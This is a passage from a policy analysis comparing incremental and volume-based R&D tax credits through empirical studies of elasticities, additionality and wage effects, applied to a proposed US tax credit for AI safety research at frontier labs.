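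A fall in average research time doesn't prove waste, since a small company that assigns an engineer to research two days a week lowers the average even if the work is new. But Courtioux and Métivier also compared research claims with dividend payments and concluded that at least 14 percent of claimants received a windfall. They would concentrate the credit on people who spend much of their time on research.

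### Comparisons across countries

Two statistical comparisons favor incremental credits. *How Does the Evolution of R&D Tax Incentives Schemes Impact Their Effectiveness?* (Blandinières and Steinbrenner, 2021) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies. One of its two datasets contains 227 estimates, from 21 studies, of how research responds to its after-tax cost. The average estimated response was about twice as strong for incremental credits as for other designs.

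*The Design of R&D Tax Incentive Schemes and Firm Innovation* (Koski and Fornaro, 2022) uses national data from 25 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It estimates an additionality ratio of 2.2 to 2.5 for incremental credits and about 1 for volume-based credits.

A higher elasticity for incremental credits probably reflects the countries that used them, the period, or how researchers measured the incentive, rather than the incremental design itself. An elasticity measures the response to a given cut in cost. If a credit takes 10 percent off the cost of the next project, a manager should respond the same way whether or not it also pays for existing projects. If the company is short of cash, the volume-based credit should produce a larger response.

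The composition of the meta-analysis supports this suspicion. In the first dataset, nearly all the estimates for incremental credits come from the United States, with a few from Japan and France, and the American ones all use data from before 2000. The second dataset contains 502 estimates from studies that mostly compare companies with and without access to a credit or a more generous version of it. All its incremental estimates come from the United States, while 44 percent of its total estimates concern a British volume-based scheme. Blandinières and Steinbrenner acknowledge that each dataset is skewed towards particular designs.

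Their measure also makes it hard to compare the size of the effects. To combine studies that used different units, they converted each estimate to a partial correlation:

Partial correlation = t / √(t² + d)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and d is roughly the number of observations. The result measures how closely research spending follows the incentive, not how many dollars of research the incentive adds. An incremental credit gives companies very different rates depending on their past spending, while a volume-based credit may give most of them the same rate. Research spending can therefore follow an incremental credit more closely even if companies respond equally to each dollar of incentive.

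Koski and Fornaro do report a response in dollars, but they calculate it indirectly. They first estimate a user-cost elasticity, e, for each design. They then apply the same formula to all of them:

Additionality ratio = [1 / (1 − t)] × e / [e × (1 − B) + B]

In this formula, t is the corporate tax rate and B is an index of the after-tax cost of research. B equals 1 when the tax system neither favors nor penalizes research. With a tax rate of 25 percent and an index of 0.83, an elasticity of 2.1 gives a ratio of about 2.4, and an elasticity of 0.8 gives about 1.1. Both ratios are close to the published results for large companies.

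The formula calculates the cost as if the government paid the marginal rate on all research, so it leaves out the money that a base saves. The higher ratio for incremental credits therefore comes entirely from their higher elasticity. If the elasticities were the same, the formula would give every design the same ratio, even though a credit with a good base would cost much less.

The elasticities are uncertain. For large companies, the 95 percent range for the ratio is 1.2 to 3.4 for incremental credits and 0.1 to 1.9 for volume-based ones. Koski and Fornaro allow for lasting differences between countries, but a government may make its credit more generous while also expanding universities or attracting research-intensive industries. They say their results don't establish cause and effect. They also class the US credit as incremental, although most companies that claim it get something close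 to a flat rate.

Reviews that consider more than how strongly companies respond to a given incentive tend to be less favorable to incremental credits. A 2012 review by Köhler and colleagues, part of a compendium by the British innovation body NESTA, emphasizes that these credits are complex and their payments unpredictable. Straathof and colleagues, in a 2014 study for the European Commission summarized by Blandinières and Steinbrenner, add that a rolling base encourages companies to increase research gradually when a single large investment might be better. The study also found that the effects of credits differ between countries and types of company, with some evidence of larger effects at start-ups.

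The disagreement is partly about what makes a credit effective. Two illustrative credits for a company that would otherwise spend $100 million on research show how the answer can change:

| | Incremental credit with a rolling base | Volume-based credit |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal effective rate | 2.3% | 10% |
| User-cost elasticity | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Extra research | $4.6m | $8m |
| Cost to the government | $2.4m | $10.8m |
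| Additionality ratio | 1.9 | 0.74 |

The incremental credit produces more research per unit of incentive and per dollar of cost, but the volume-based credit produces more research in total. Either credit could look better, depending on which of these results a study measured.

### Small companies and large ones

Differences by company size are easier to interpret, because researchers can compare companies in the same country under the same rules. Rao and Simcoe's review collects these estimates:

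| Country and period | Companies | User-cost elasticity | Additionality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 OECD countries, 2000–2021 | All sizes | Small 1.4, medium 1.2, large 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Netherlands, 1996–2004 | About 150 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Small 3.2, large 0.8 |
| United Kingdom, 2002–2011 | About 3,000 small | 1.6 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| United Kingdom, same data | 5,700 small | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Canada, 2000–2007 | 7,239 very small | 0.7 to 4.6 | Not estimated |
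| United States, 1980–1991 | About 1,000 manufacturers | 1.0 to 1.5 | 2.0 |
| United States, 1984–1989 | 116 multinationals | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| United States, 1981–1991 | Corporate tax returns | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The first row, from a 2025 study by Appelt and colleagues, is the most useful for a safety credit because it covers many countries, recent years and large companies. Small companies responded almost three times as strongly as large ones. The overall ratio is only 0.66 because large companies do most of the research and so receive most of the money. Large companies also receive most of the money in the United States, where corporations with gross receipts above $250 million claim more than 85 percent of federal research credits.

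The usual explanation for why small companies respond more is that they have more trouble raising money. The Canadian evidence supports this. Koski and Fornaro report that research rose more at companies that owed no tax and so took the credit as a cash refund. But large companies don't always respond less. Kasahara and colleagues cite a study by Koga of 904 Japanese manufacturers from 1989 to 1998, which found an elasticity of 0.68 for all companies and 1.03 for large ones.

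Two careful studies of one British reform used different methods and found very different elasticities, which is a good reason not to rely on any single estimate. The 2008 reform let more companies claim a generous rate for small and medium-sized businesses. Guceri and Liu compared companies that gained access to that rate with others that didn't, and found an elasticity of 1.6. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared companies just below the new size limit with companies just above it, and found 4.1. In an earlier version of their study, research almost doubled at the companies below the limit and patenting rose by 60 percent.

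The Dutch ratio of 3.2 for small companies also deserves caution. Under a volume-based credit like the Dutch one, the ratio can't be far above the elasticity, so small companies would need an elasticity much higher than the 0.6 to 0.8 in the table.

The old American ratios are high partly because the credit was incremental. Hall's 1993 study, for example, found a ratio of 2.0 with an elasticity of 1.0 to 1.5, a combination that a volume-based credit could not produce. This is some of the best evidence that a base can save money in practice. But the data are more than 30 years old and come largely from a time when the rolling base gave many companies little incentive to do more research. The high ratios therefore don't mean the credit led to much research.

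The measured response also depends on how many years a study covers. Kasahara and colleagues describe a study of nine countries by Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen, which found that a 10 percent fall in the cost of research raised spending by 1.4 percent in the first year and by about 10.9 percent in the long run. In that study's model, 86.8 percent of one year's effect carries over to the next, so half of the long-run effect takes about five years to appear. The Japanese study covers only the first year of the new credit, which may partly explain its low estimate.

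### When the money goes into pay

These studies mostly measure spending, which can rise even if companies do no more research. Rao and Simcoe cite Goolsbee's 1998 argument that if the number of scientists and engineers can't grow quickly, a subsidy may raise their pay instead of the amount of research they do.

The table illustrates a 10 percent volume-based credit. It assumes that all research spending goes on staff, that every employer of these researchers gets the credit, and that employers want one percent more research for each one percent fall in its cost. The figures are approximate.

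| Growth in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1% | Change in pay | Change in research | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10% | 0 | +10% |
| 0.5% | +6.7% | +3.3% | +10% |
| 2% | +3.3% | +6.7% | +10% |
| No limit at current pay | 0 | +10% | +10% |

A study of spending would find an elasticity of about one in every row, so it couldn't distinguish a credit that produced a lot of research from one that produced none. An incremental credit has the same problem, because higher pay can raise a lab's spending above a base set in dollars even if its staff does the same work.

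There is some evidence that credits do more than raise pay. Koski and Fornaro describe another study of the British reform, by Guceri, which found that most of the extra spending went to hiring research staff and that salaries did not rise significantly. Rao and Simcoe add that patents generally increase along with research spending.

These findings are only partly reassuring. If a credit raises pay throughout a country, it also raises pay at companies that don't claim it, so comparing claimants with other companies will miss much of the increase. The comparison can also treat research as new when claimants gained it by hiring staff away from the other companies. The small companies in the British case were hiring from a large national workforce. A safety credit would reach most of the main employers of a much smaller group of specialists at once, so more of the credit would probably go to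 higher pay.

### Applying the estimates to AI labs

An elasticity of 0.5 is a more sensible starting point for a frontier lab than the higher figures for small companies. Small companies appear to respond strongly because they have trouble raising money, which is much less of a problem for the largest labs. The higher figures may be a better guide to a safety start-up, if it can collect the credit before it makes a profit.

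A credit for one kind of research could still produce a larger response than a general credit. A company needs more money and staff to expand its research as a whole, but a lab can also expand safety research by moving people and computing from its other research. If a lab spends $2 billion on other research and $40 million on safety, moving 1 percent of the larger budget would raise safety spending by half. None of these studies estimates how readily companies shift resources this way, and spending data can't distinguish a real shift from relabelling of the kind found in China.

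The French evidence on part-time research is relevant because many people at AI labs probably divide their time between safety and product work. Courtioux and Métivier suggest limiting research credits to people who spend most of their time on research. A similar limit for safety work would make claims easier to check, but it would also exclude safety work by engineers who mostly build products.

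Fast growth makes it harder to predict how quickly AI labs would respond to a credit. An established company may need years to change its research staff, while a lab that is constantly hiring can assign its next recruits to safety without dismissing anyone. A shortage of suitable recruits would slow that shift. The studies don't show which effect would be stronger.

Growth in lab spending would also make a credit's effect hard to detect. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent volume-based credit would raise a lab's safety research by about 5 percent. A lab that doubles its spending every year grows by that much in less than four weeks. In France, more than 26,000 companies declared research, but CNEPI still found it hard to estimate what they would have done without the credit, because any company with qualifying research could claim it. There are only a few frontier labs and all of them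 would be eligible, so Congress might never be able to tell from spending data whether a safety credit had worked.

Large labs can also move research between countries. Koski and Fornaro describe a study by Knoll and colleagues, which found that multinational companies produced more patents in countries that improved their tax incentives and fewer elsewhere, with no clear change in the total. A US credit could similarly lead a lab to move a safety team from London to San Francisco. The credit would then appear to have increased American safety research, but the worldwide total would be unchanged.
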